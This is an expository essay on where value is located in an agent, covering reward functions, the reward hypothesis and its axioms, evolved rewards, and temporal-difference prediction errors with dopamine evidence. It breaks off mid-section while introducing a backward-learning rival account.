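# Where value is located in an agent: outside rewards and internal states

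## Reward, value and the boundary of an agent

An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. An animal looking for food, a person choosing a job and a program playing chess are all agents. An agent must therefore treat some outcomes as better than others. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience, economics and machine learning call that ranking "value", but they disagree about where it comes from. Some treat it as a score supplied by something outside the agent. Others trace it to the errors an agent makes in predicting such scores, to a calculation from the agent's own needs, to evidence for the agent's model of itself, or to bodily states that bias a choice. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because they draw the line around "the agent" in different places and use "value" for different quantities.

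### A hungry and thirsty mouse

An animal that needs both food and water, but can take only one at a time, is about the simplest case of an agent that has to rank its options. Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay where he was. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, "Buridan's ass". Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) turned the puzzle into an experiment in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. They restricted the food and water of laboratory mice, held each mouse's head still, and put two spouts within equal reach, one for water and one for salted liquid food. On about two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse received whichever one it licked towards first. Trained mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they were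 full.

The mice did not get stuck. Nor did they satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, or serve the larger need until the two levelled out and then alternate, or choose at random. They made the same choice many times in a row and then switched abruptly. Need did matter: the thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the likelier it was to choose water on a given trial. But the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did, and when the two needs were roughly balanced the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time. (The researchers measured thirst at any moment by how much water the mouse went on to collect before it stopped, so "need" here is an inference from later behaviour and not a reading from the blood.)

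They also used light to switch on a group of neurons for ten seconds at a time. These neurons normally respond when the body's fluids become too concentrated. Mice that had already eaten and drunk their fill began choosing water again, though not every time. The experiment used only two mice. The spout, the odour and the water were the same as before, so the change that made the water worth drinking was inside the mouse.

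### The reinforcement learning loop

Most of the vocabulary for discussing such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can improve its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, called the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that maps states, or states together with actions, to those numbers. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

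For the mouse, a state might consist of the odour in the air and how hungry and thirsty the animal is. The actions are to lick left, lick right or do neither. The reward signal might be 1 for a drop of water when the mouse is thirsty and 0 for the same drop when it is not. One policy is to lick left nine times in ten when the odour comes, though this would probably be a poor policy.

The agent's objective is the total of the reward signals still to come, with later ones usually counting for less. That total is the return:

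Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward signal that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that food yields a reward signal of 0.7 on the next step and water yields 1 on the third step, with nothing afterwards in either case. If γ is 0.9, the return from water is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so water is the better choice. If γ is 0.8, the return from water falls to 0.64, so food is better. The change in discounting alone reverses the choice, since the food, the water and the animal's needs are the same in both cases.

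An agent cannot know its return in advance, since that depends on chance and on its own later choices. What it can work with is an average. The value of a state s, for an agent following policy π, is the return it can expect from there:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, π]

The E stands for "expected value", the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If the animal's policy is to go for water half the time and food half the time, and γ is 0.9, the value of its starting position is halfway between 0.81 and 0.70, or 0.755. If its policy is always to go for water, the same position has a value of 0.81. Real agents rarely have the information to calculate V exactly, so they estimate it from experience, correcting the estimate when events turn out better or worse than predicted. This learned estimate is the agent's value function, and it can cover actions as well as states.

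Reward and value can therefore differ. Haas gives the example of making coffee in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind. Drinking a cup of coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding still has a high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee.

### Where the agent stops

In reinforcement learning, the boundary between agent and environment need not be the surface of the animal's body. Haas defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change at will and can only interact with, and in many applications this includes parts of the agent's own body. By this definition, a mouse's thirst belongs to the environment, because the mouse cannot simply decide to stop being thirsty.

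*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) draws the agent's boundary even more narrowly. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, starts from the field's standard diagram, in which a "critic" in the environment converts states into reward signals and passes them to the agent. He takes the agent to be only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, not a whole animal receiving rewards from the outside world. Everything else is that component's environment, including much of the brain, so the critic is outside the agent but still part of the animal's nervous system. The agent's actions also need not be movements, since secreting a hormone can count as an action.

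So "is the reward function inside or outside?" has no answer until someone names a boundary.

| Boundary | What lies inside it | Where the mouse's reward function lies |
|---|---|---|
| The skin | Body, brain, critic and learning component | Inside |
| The nervous system | Brain, critic and learning component, but not the blood or the stomach | Inside, though it depends on conditions outside |
| The learning component | Policy and value function | Outside |

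It helps here to separate two things that everyday speech calls "reward". Barto quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, for whom rewards are "objects or events that make us come back for more". Reward signals, by contrast, are something that neurons in the brain produce. The water is a reward in Schultz's sense and sits in the spout. The reward signal arises in the mouse, and a sated mouse at the same spout may produce none. (Confusingly, many learning systems also contain an "adaptive critic", which learns to predict return. That one belongs to the agent, because it is a value function under another name.)

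To make room for all this, Barto divides the environment into an external part, beyond the organism, and an internal part within it, and splits the state to match:

sₜ = (sₜⁱ, sₜᵉ)

The first component describes the organism's internal condition at time t, such as its blood sugar or hydration, and the second describes the world around it. Each can include many measurements. A reward signal may depend on either or both. A pat on the head can trigger one from outside, recalling a memory can trigger one from within, and water can trigger one when the organism is thirsty. Without the internal component, the same lick at the same spout would seem to produce different reward signals on different occasions for no reason.

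An older experiment, by Mollenauer in 1971, shows why psychologists thought they needed the internal component. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When Mollenauer then tested some of them well fed, they ran more slowly at once, before they could discover that food was now less rewarding, so learning from new reward signals could not explain the change. Barto concludes that motivation affects both how rewarding something is and how an animal expresses what it has already learned.

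*Intrinsically Motivated Machines* points out that all reward signals arise inside the animal, and that most of them draw on both internal and external information. A food signal depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food, and a curiosity signal depends on outside events as well as on how well the animal could predict them. Making the agent's boundary explicit therefore undermines the common distinction between extrinsic rewards, which are said to come from outside the agent, and intrinsic ones, such as the satisfaction of curiosity, which are said to come from inside.

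Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, accept that hunger might be treated as part of an agent's environment, much as an apple is. But moods and moral attitudes also affect value, since a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian, and Juechems and Summerfield find it harder to regard these as properties of an external world. Their objection is somewhat weaker against Barto's version, in which "external" means external to one learning component, not to the person's mind. Even so, if moods and convictions all belong to the environment, very little is left as "the agent", and few people would recognise themselves in it.

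Barto concedes that even the organism's outer boundary may not be easy to define, and that one organism might contain several learning agents, each with its own reward signal. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that whether a system is an agent can only be measured relative to a reference frame, because each property that philosophers have proposed as essential to agency depends on one. If they are right, there is no fact about where the mouse "really" ends that could settle where its rewards come from.

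### Three questions about value

Someone who asks where an agent's value is located may be asking any of the following.

1. Where does the reward function sit, relative to a stated boundary?
2. Which quantity carries value: the reward signal, the expected return or something else?
3. How does a choice consult that quantity?

Reinforcement learning theory does not specify where the reward function is located. As Barto notes, the mathematics takes the reward signal as given and does not cover the processes that generate it. This is not a puzzle for artificial agents, because a researcher usually writes the function, but nobody does this for animals. Haas assumes only that minds unconsciously assign rewards to sensory input, and takes no position on how they do it.

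Philosophers have used the same theory to reach different conclusions about which quantity carries value. Haas describes Timothy Schroeder's view that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. This view fits wanting the coffee but was never meant to cover wanting to grind the beans. Haas defends a rival view that covers both because it counts expected value as well as reward.

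Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that even the two together are incomplete, because an agent's values also show in how it divides up its options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes in the rule that separates meat from dairy, and has no feeling for it. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Similarly, a mouse that lumped both spouts together as "something to swallow" could not learn to prefer one over the other, whatever its reward function.

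Two agents can also agree on every value and still choose differently, because they select actions in different ways. Aronowitz describes a common rule in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. An agent might instead plan ahead with a model of its surroundings, or follow a policy that it adjusts directly, without value estimates. In the two-spout experiment, a mouse that compared its needs afresh on every trial should have alternated between spouts as its hunger and thirst approached balance, but Richman and colleagues saw long runs of the same choice. Even a perfect measurement of hunger and thirst would not have reliably predicted the next choice.

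### Detected, computed and felt

Three verbs recur in answers to these questions, and each needs a fixed meaning.

An agent detects value if some part of it registers that value without having to work it out. A few researchers have nicknamed dopamine neurons, brain cells with a central role in reward learning, the "reward retina", as if they sensed reward in the environment the way the eye senses light. Juechems and Summerfield object that the taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, and that the agent must infer its value. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* describes a mouse experiment in which one tone signalled food and another signalled water, and the response of dopamine neurons to the tones depended on the animals' needs. The neurons were evidently not registering the tone alone, but they might still have been detecting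 something that other circuits had already worked out.

An agent computes value if it derives that value from other quantities. For example, it might average past returns, or work out how much closer a sip of water would bring the body to the hydration level it maintains.

"Felt" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. In a weak sense, value is felt if it influences the choice through a bodily state that the agent senses, or through the brain's simulation of such a state, which is roughly what "somatic marker" means. In a strong sense, value is felt only if the agent consciously experiences something as pleasant or unpleasant. A robot that monitors its own battery might meet the weak condition without anyone supposing that it meets the strong one. Standard reinforcement learning theory includes neither condition. Barto observes that the theory does not include feelings of pleasantness,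 and grants that it may therefore omit an important dimension, though not one that a theory of optimization needs.

Detection, computation and feeling can all be involved in a single drink. Neurons detect that the mouse's body fluids are too concentrated, other circuits may compute how much a drink would help, and the mouse may feel thirsty while it drinks. Detecting the concentration is not the same as detecting value, because that information would be useless to an animal that didn't need to keep its fluids in balance. A theorist who holds that value is computed and one who holds that it is felt may be describing different stages of the same drink. They contradict each other only if they mean the same quantity by "value" and draw the agent's boundary in the same place.

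## Value as a score supplied from outside

The simplest account of value follows the reinforcement learning loop directly. Something outside the agent scores what happens, and an outcome is good if it adds to the total. This fairly describes a program learning a video game. Whether it also describes a mouse depends on whether a running score can express everything an agent might want, and on what could be producing the score.

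### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who founded reinforcement learning with Barto, proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. It claims that we can understand every goal or purpose as an attempt to maximize the expected total of a "received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, and the signal is the reward. On this view, winning at chess, staying warm and bringing up kind children would all amount to collecting as large a total as possible from some stream of numbers.

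In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, about where intelligence comes from rather than what goals are. They proposed that perception, language, social skills and other abilities all serve the maximization of reward, and that an agent could acquire them by pursuing it. Someone might accept that a number can represent any goal and still doubt that a learner would acquire language by trying to maximize one.

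The claims do support each other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, the reward hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Sutton gave the same definition in a conversation that AIhub published, and agreed that it was "not unfair" to read him as saying that an agent trying to maximize reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent.

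Neither claim specifies what the reward is. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out that even for a squirrel, Silver and his co-authors suggest survival time, reproductive success or the avoidance of pain as possible rewards. Their kitchen robot might maximize how healthily its user eats, the user's positive feedback or the user's endorphin levels, and each choice would produce a very different robot.

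### Which preferences a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a theorem. They begin with histories, where a history is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. A goal, on their reading, is a preference between histories, or between lotteries that produce one history or another with some probability. They then ask when a Markov reward can reproduce those preferences. "Markov" means that the reward depends only on the agent's latest observation and action, whatever came before. Their answer is that a suitable Markov reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. In that case every history h has a utility u(h), which is higher for histories that the agent prefers, and

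u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is a single step of experience, t·h is that step followed by the history h, and r(t) is the reward for the step. The discount γ(t) works like the γ in the return, but it may vary with the kind of step. If a drink of water has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9, two drinks in a row have a utility of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that is equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement, but one that has no view on whether a life in music would be better than a life in medicine does not. A small bonus helps to distinguish indifference from having no view. Someone who was indifferent between the two careers would choose whichever paid an extra £10 a year,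 while someone who could not compare them would still be unable to say which was better.

Transitivity rules out cycles, such as a mouse preferring water to food, food to sleep and sleep to water. No three numbers could represent those preferences, since water's number would have to be larger than food's, food's larger than sleep's, and sleep's larger than water's.

Under independence, someone who prefers apples to bananas should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate, and the same should hold at any other odds. A goal that includes a limit can violate this condition. Suppose an animal's goal is to gather as much food as it can while keeping its average risk of being caught to at most 1.5 percent a trip. A nearby patch yields 2 units of food at a risk of 1 percent, a distant patch yields 5 units at 3 percent, and staying in the burrow yields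 nothing at no risk. The nearby patch is better because the distant one is over the limit. Now suppose the animal tosses a fair coin before each trip and stays in the burrow on tails. The nearby patch then averages 1 unit at 0.5 percent. The distant patch averages 2.5 units at 1.5 percent, which is within the limit, so it is now the better choice. Bowling and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a more abstract example, and no reward function can reproduce it.

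Continuity requires a break-even point. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as having B for certain. Take someone who prefers a pound to a penny and a penny to death, but who would keep the penny rather than accept the slightest chance of death for the pound. For this person there is no break-even point. (Most people who describe themselves this way will still cross a road to pick up a pound.)

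Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same step before two histories may shrink the difference between them by the factor γ(t), but it may not reverse their order. If an hour's wait has a discount of 0.9, an animal that prefers water to food by 10 units now must prefer water in an hour to food in an hour by 9. A taste for variety breaks this axiom. Suppose a diner wants soup after a meal of pasta, and pasta after a meal of soup. If she prefers one dish when she has had no previous meal, one of the two previous meals reverses that preference, which would require a negative discount. If she has no preference without a previous meal, no discount could create one.

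The first four axioms still guarantee a kind of reward, the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require a complete memory of the past, which most agents lack. The diner's problem can be fixed by including what she ate last in her current observation, so that a Markov reward can depend on it. The same fix works for an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and strongly dislikes variance in the total. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, but this requires remembering the first number.

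### Whose preferences?

Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for constructing the reward function. It sorts short histories by preference, then uses break-even gambles to measure how much better one is than another. The utility of a single step is its reward. To find the discount, the procedure compares doing something twice with doing it once. If one drink has a utility of 1 and two have a utility of 1.9, the discount is 1.9/1 − 1 = 0.9. The procedure derives rewards from the agent's preferences, but it doesn't explain why the agent preferred water in the first place.

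The preferences can belong to a designer instead of the agent. Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective when the reward is part of the agent's observations or the agent can compute it from them. They call goals objective when a designer has the preferences and sends the agent a reward signal. ("Objective" here does not mean impartial or correct.) The designer may see more than the agent does, and can lower the reward if, for example, a cleaning robot pushes dust under the sofa, out of range of its own camera. The theorem also holds for objective goals, with the designer's histories in place of the agent's.

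So the theorem is no evidence that value comes from outside. A mouse that works out the worth of a drink from its own thirst and a robot whose programmer sends it points might satisfy the same axioms. Hadi's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* describes a March 2026 seminar at which David Abel, a co-author of the theorem, took much the same view. Abel said that researchers can address separately whether rewards can capture preferences and where rewards come from, though the answers bear on each other. Anyone who accepts the five axioms can still ask how the mechanism that produces rewards came to satisfy them.

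### Is one number enough?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis among three assumptions too deeply ingrained in their field. They would abandon the other two, which are the habit of modelling environments carefully while neglecting agents and the idea that learning ends once the agent has found a solution. They criticise the reward hypothesis less strongly, arguing that anyone who writes down a reward function accepts all five axioms, often without noticing, and that some goals may not fit them.

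Completeness is their main example. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. In what respect is a walk on the beach greater than breakfast? At the seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik raised the harder case of the painter Gauguin, whose obligations to his family and drive to paint may have had no common scale.

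Michael DeWeese defended reward on practical grounds. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that works for beach walks and apples alike. Apparent violations of the axioms might come from the shortcuts that limited brains have to take. A common currency would explain how people choose between such different things. But a person can toss a coin between two options she cannot compare, so choosing does not show that she had ranked them. Stable trade-offs would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have any for cases like Gauguin's.

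Risk raises a similar problem. Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox, in which many people violate independence. They prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that nothing has replaced an 89 percent chance of a million in both options, which under independence should not change the preference. Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing having a goal from behaving well in pursuit of it. That seems fair, but if inconsistent choices do not count against the axioms, consistent ones can hardly count in their favour, and it becomes difficult to say what would show that a mouse's goals satisfy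 them.

Vamplew and colleagues object to using a single number as the reward. Silver and his co-authors had written that one number can stand for a weighted combination of objectives. But suppose one meal scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. The third meal can't come first under any weights, because its weighted average is always 4 and one of the others always averages at least 5. An agent that judged each meal by its lower score would choose the third. This argument works well against weighted sums but is weaker against scalar reward, since a designer could set the reward to the lower of the two scores. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case with strict priorities, where no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. Such priorities violate continuity, so no scalar reward can represent them.

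Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that receives separate signals for food and water can learn about both at once and switch as soon as its priorities change, while an agent that has only received the combined number has no basis for adjusting. They accept, however, that a single number is sufficient for some of the abilities that Silver and his co-authors list, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the programme more broadly and traces it to *Homo economicus* and radical behaviourism, though these origins do not show that it is wrong.

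In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), the cognitive scientist Mani Hamidi and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon concede that having many drives is not in itself a problem for scalar reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. They argue that the problem comes from the lethal limits on many bodily variables. An animal needs to keep its temperature within bounds, for example, and gains nothing by maximizing it. They liken such goals to the foraging problem above, where the best policy is random. Going to the distant patch on a quarter of trips and the nearby patch on the rest brings in 2.75 units at exactly 1.5 percent risk. A scalar reward, by contrast, can always be maximized without randomizing.

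It is less clear that animals have goals of this form. The reversal depends on a cap on average risk, but an animal that passes a lethal limit, such as by overheating, dies and collects no more reward. An ordinary reward function can represent that without a cap. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution violates completeness, because grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches and neither is better than the other. That may be true, but the axiom is about one agent's preferences between outcomes, so a grasshopper can have complete preferences even if it is neither better nor worse than grass.

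### The reward paradox

Even if one number is enough, something has to produce it. Juechems and Summerfield argue that nothing outside an animal can produce it. They call this the reward paradox, and it rests on two premises.

One premise is that animals in nature receive no score from outside. A program learning to play Ms. Pac-Man receives points for eating pellets because somebody wrote the game that way, but in a forest or a field, nothing outside the animal measures the consequences of its actions. This premise is hard to dispute, because food and injury are events that still have to be converted into numbers.

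The other premise is that animals have no separate channel for rewards. The Ms. Pac-Man program receives changes in the score through a dedicated input. A human player only sees the score on the screen, along with the ghosts and the pellets, and has to care about it for it to be rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield hold that natural rewards, such as the taste of an apple, also reach animals through the same senses as everything else, and they conclude that rewards must be intrinsic.

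Laboratory experiments tend to hide how a reward's value depends on the animal's internal state. A researcher who gives water to a thirsty monkey can treat the volume of water as the reward, and the session ends when the monkey has drunk enough to stop working, so the data don't capture the effect of thirst. Juechems and Summerfield also note that a game-playing program's reward disappears once the program has learned from it, whereas food stays in the body and wages stay in the bank, where they change what the owner needs next.

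The premise about channels is the weaker one, and Juechems and Summerfield say only that a dedicated channel for reward is not obvious. If Barto is right to draw the agent's boundary around the learning component alone, such a channel could well exist, running from one part of the brain to another. The paradox would then count against the picture of an animal receiving rewards from the world, but not against reinforcement learning, whose theory doesn't depend on where reward comes from. How the rest of the brain determines the reward would remain an open question.

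### Evolution as the designer

Evolution could explain where an animal's reward function comes from, since animals whose brains produced reward signals for eating left more descendants than animals whose brains did not. Juechems and Summerfield accept this explanation for basic needs such as hunger and fatigue, which the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, signals to dopamine neurons. But they doubt that it explains much about why someone wants to climb a mountain or become a lawyer.

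Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the idea into something they could simulate. They separate an agent's reward function r, from which it learns during its life, from a fitness function F, which scores the life as a whole. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from r. The definition depends on the agent as well as the environments, so a reward function that suits one learner may not suit another.

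In one experiment the agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Eating kept it from being hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

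| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row is the important one, since the agent was hungry nearly all the time. In that row, the best reward function penalizes thirst by 0.04, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and reward functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding kept the agent from eating often enough.

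In another experiment, food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still made opening boxes rewarding. Agents that learned from it spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which would look like play to an observer, and were ready to eat at nearly full speed as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

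If evolution set the reward function, it need not have rewarded reproduction itself. Vamplew and colleagues likewise observe that in real animals, reproduction is not a primary reinforcer, while sexual pleasure and contact with offspring are. The gap between fitness and reward is useful because learners are limited. An agent rewarded only for eating would learn that it needs to drink if it had unlimited experience. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe a well-chosen reward function as a way for a designer to compensate for an agent's limited computing resources.

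Some of the effect may come from the learning method. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simplest fitness-based reward did so badly because it was never negative. Negative rewards encourage exploration by making familiar actions look worse than untried ones. This can explain only part of the effect, because a more flexible fitness-based reward, which could be negative, also did worse than the rewards that penalized thirst.

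A bigger limitation is that Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function themselves and searched the reward functions exhaustively, so their agents' rewards still depend on an outside score, now used to select the reward functions. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to nature by letting rewards evolve as simulated agents are born and die. Rewards for movement were smaller where food was sparser or moved around periodically, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Selection can apparently shape rewards this way, but only while the rewards affect which agents survive.

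Hamidi and Deacon think that appealing to evolution only postpones the question. Reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Theories of bodily regulation derive reward from setpoints and attribute the setpoints to evolution. But evolution requires things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain why such things exist. Hamidi and Deacon try to end this regress with thermodynamics. A candle flame burns through the wax that sustains it, whereas a bacterium uses energy to keep itself going. Their model of the simplest self-maintaining system is a set of molecules that help to produce one another, inside a shell that forms from their by-products. The shell holds the molecules together, and the molecules rebuild the shell when it breaks. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting, by a standard that no designer has to set.

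They admit that they have not shown how a process of this kind could produce Darwinian selection in a brain, and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a theory of agency. The regress may also matter less than they suggest. It is a problem for explaining why anything is good for an organism at all, but a biologist can explain why water is rewarding to a thirsty mouse without first explaining the origin of life.

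The evolutionary reply has a different weakness as a defence of outside scoring. In Bowling and colleagues' account of objective goals, a designer has preferences, observes what happens and sends the agent a signal. Natural selection does none of these things. A mouse that drinks salt water senses the taste and, later, the change in its blood, but it gets no signal about its reproductive prospects. Evolution can explain how a reward function came to be inside the mouse, but that explanation concedes Juechems and Summerfield's point. At most, the mouse inherits a rule, which its own brain has to apply each time to what it senses.

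## Value and reward prediction errors

An animal whose brain produces its own rewards must still learn which sights, sounds and actions lead to them. The leading account of that learning depends on a single quantity, the reward prediction error, which many neuroscientists believe dopamine neurons signal. This error is different from value, and in a well-trained animal the two hardly resemble each other. People easily confuse them because the error rises when events are better than expected and falls when they are worse.

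### Three trials with a tone and a drop of water

The return from any moment is the next reward signal plus the discounted return from the moment after. If an agent's value estimates are accurate, they obey the same rule on average: the value of the present state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. When the two sides differ, the difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

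δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

The agent then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, called the learning rate:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

The agent can learn before the final outcome because it uses its estimate of the next state's value in place of all the later rewards. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that Sutton and Barto introduced this method in the 1980s and that programs trained with it learned to play backgammon and chess at master level.

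Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times, and a drop of water with a reward signal of 1 always follows it. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and all estimates start at 0. For simplicity, the estimate for the waiting period before the tone stays at 0, which is reasonable if tones are rare.

On the first trial the tone has no value for the animal, so the error when it sounds is 0. The water then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that is added to the tone's value. On the second trial the tone raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5, an error of 0.5, and the water produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial the error at the water is 0.25. If the water fails to come on the fourth trial, the animal has predicted 0.875 and received nothing, so the error is −0.875.

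| Trial | Value of the tone before the trial | Error at the tone | Error when the water is due | Value of the tone after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no water) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The two errors in each row add up to the water delivered, which is 1 on the first three trials and 0 on the last. Learning therefore moves the error earlier without getting rid of it.

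If the model divides the delay between tone and water into several states, the error moves back through them one at a time. With two states, an error of 0.5 appears midway through the delay on the second trial, and an error of 0.25 first appears at the tone on the third. Researchers disagree about whether anything in the brain moves backwards like this.

### Why an error is not a value

After many trials, the tone has a value of 1 and the error at the water is 0. The water still produces a reward signal of 1, but it is now fully predicted, and the error for anything fully predicted is zero, however good it is.

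A prediction error can also be positive when the outcome is bad. Someone who expects a fine of £100 and receives one of £60 has a positive error of 40, but would still rather not be fined. The error measures a change in estimated value, counting any reward that has just arrived. A diner who always chose the restaurant with the largest last error would pass over an excellent one that was as good as expected for a mediocre one that was slightly better than expected.

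If dopamine neurons carry the TD error, the nickname "reward retina" does not fit them well. They cannot simply be detecting reward, because they should hardly respond to a reward that the animal fully expects. Their activity would reflect the result of a subtraction, and the value estimates used in it must be stored somewhere else.

### The evidence from dopamine neurons

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from the midbrains of macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired more for an unexpected reward or for a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change for a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to arrive. These responses match the pattern in the table, which other researchers have since found in other species and with other recording methods,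 most clearly in the neurons that release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

A matching pattern does not prove that the animal learns from the signal. To test whether it does, researchers used blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. An animal first learns that a tone predicts an outcome. The experimenter then presents a light with the tone, followed by the same outcome. The animal learns little about the light, even though the outcome follows it every time. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by subtracting the combined prediction of all the cues present from the actual outcome. If the outcome is 1, the tone already predicts 1 and the light predicts 0, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so under their model the animal learns nothing about the light.

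If learning is blocked because there is no prediction error, creating one artificially should restore it. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) trained rats to expect sucrose after a tone, then added a light. While some of the rats were collecting the sucrose, the researchers used laser pulses to activate dopamine neurons for a second at a time. When the light later appeared alone, these rats searched for sucrose more than control rats did. Rats given the same stimulation between trials showed no such increase. The difference was clear on the first test trial but just missed statistical significance when averaged over all three.

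In another experiment, the rats expected sucrose and got plain water. The researchers stimulated some rats' dopamine neurons as the water arrived. Control rats soon lost interest in the cue, but the stimulated rats kept responding. They were still quicker than controls to reach the port the next day, without stimulation.

Adding 1 to the error has exactly the same effect on the update as adding 1 to the reward signal, so the stimulation might have made the sucrose more rewarding instead of imitating surprise. To check this, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats while they drank one of two equally liked flavours of sucrose. The rats' preference did not shift, which counts against the idea that the sucrose had become more valuable. But the stimulation was also reinforcing by itself, so it is hard to rule out that it acted as a small extra reward. The experiments establish that a well-timed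 burst of dopamine causes learning, which several rivals of the TD account also accept.

### Learning backwards from rewards

The best-developed rival reverses the direction of learning. On the TD account, an animal that meets a cue learns what tends to follow it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that an animal that meets a reward looks back for what tends to come before it. It can then work out a prediction with Bayes' rule:

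P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

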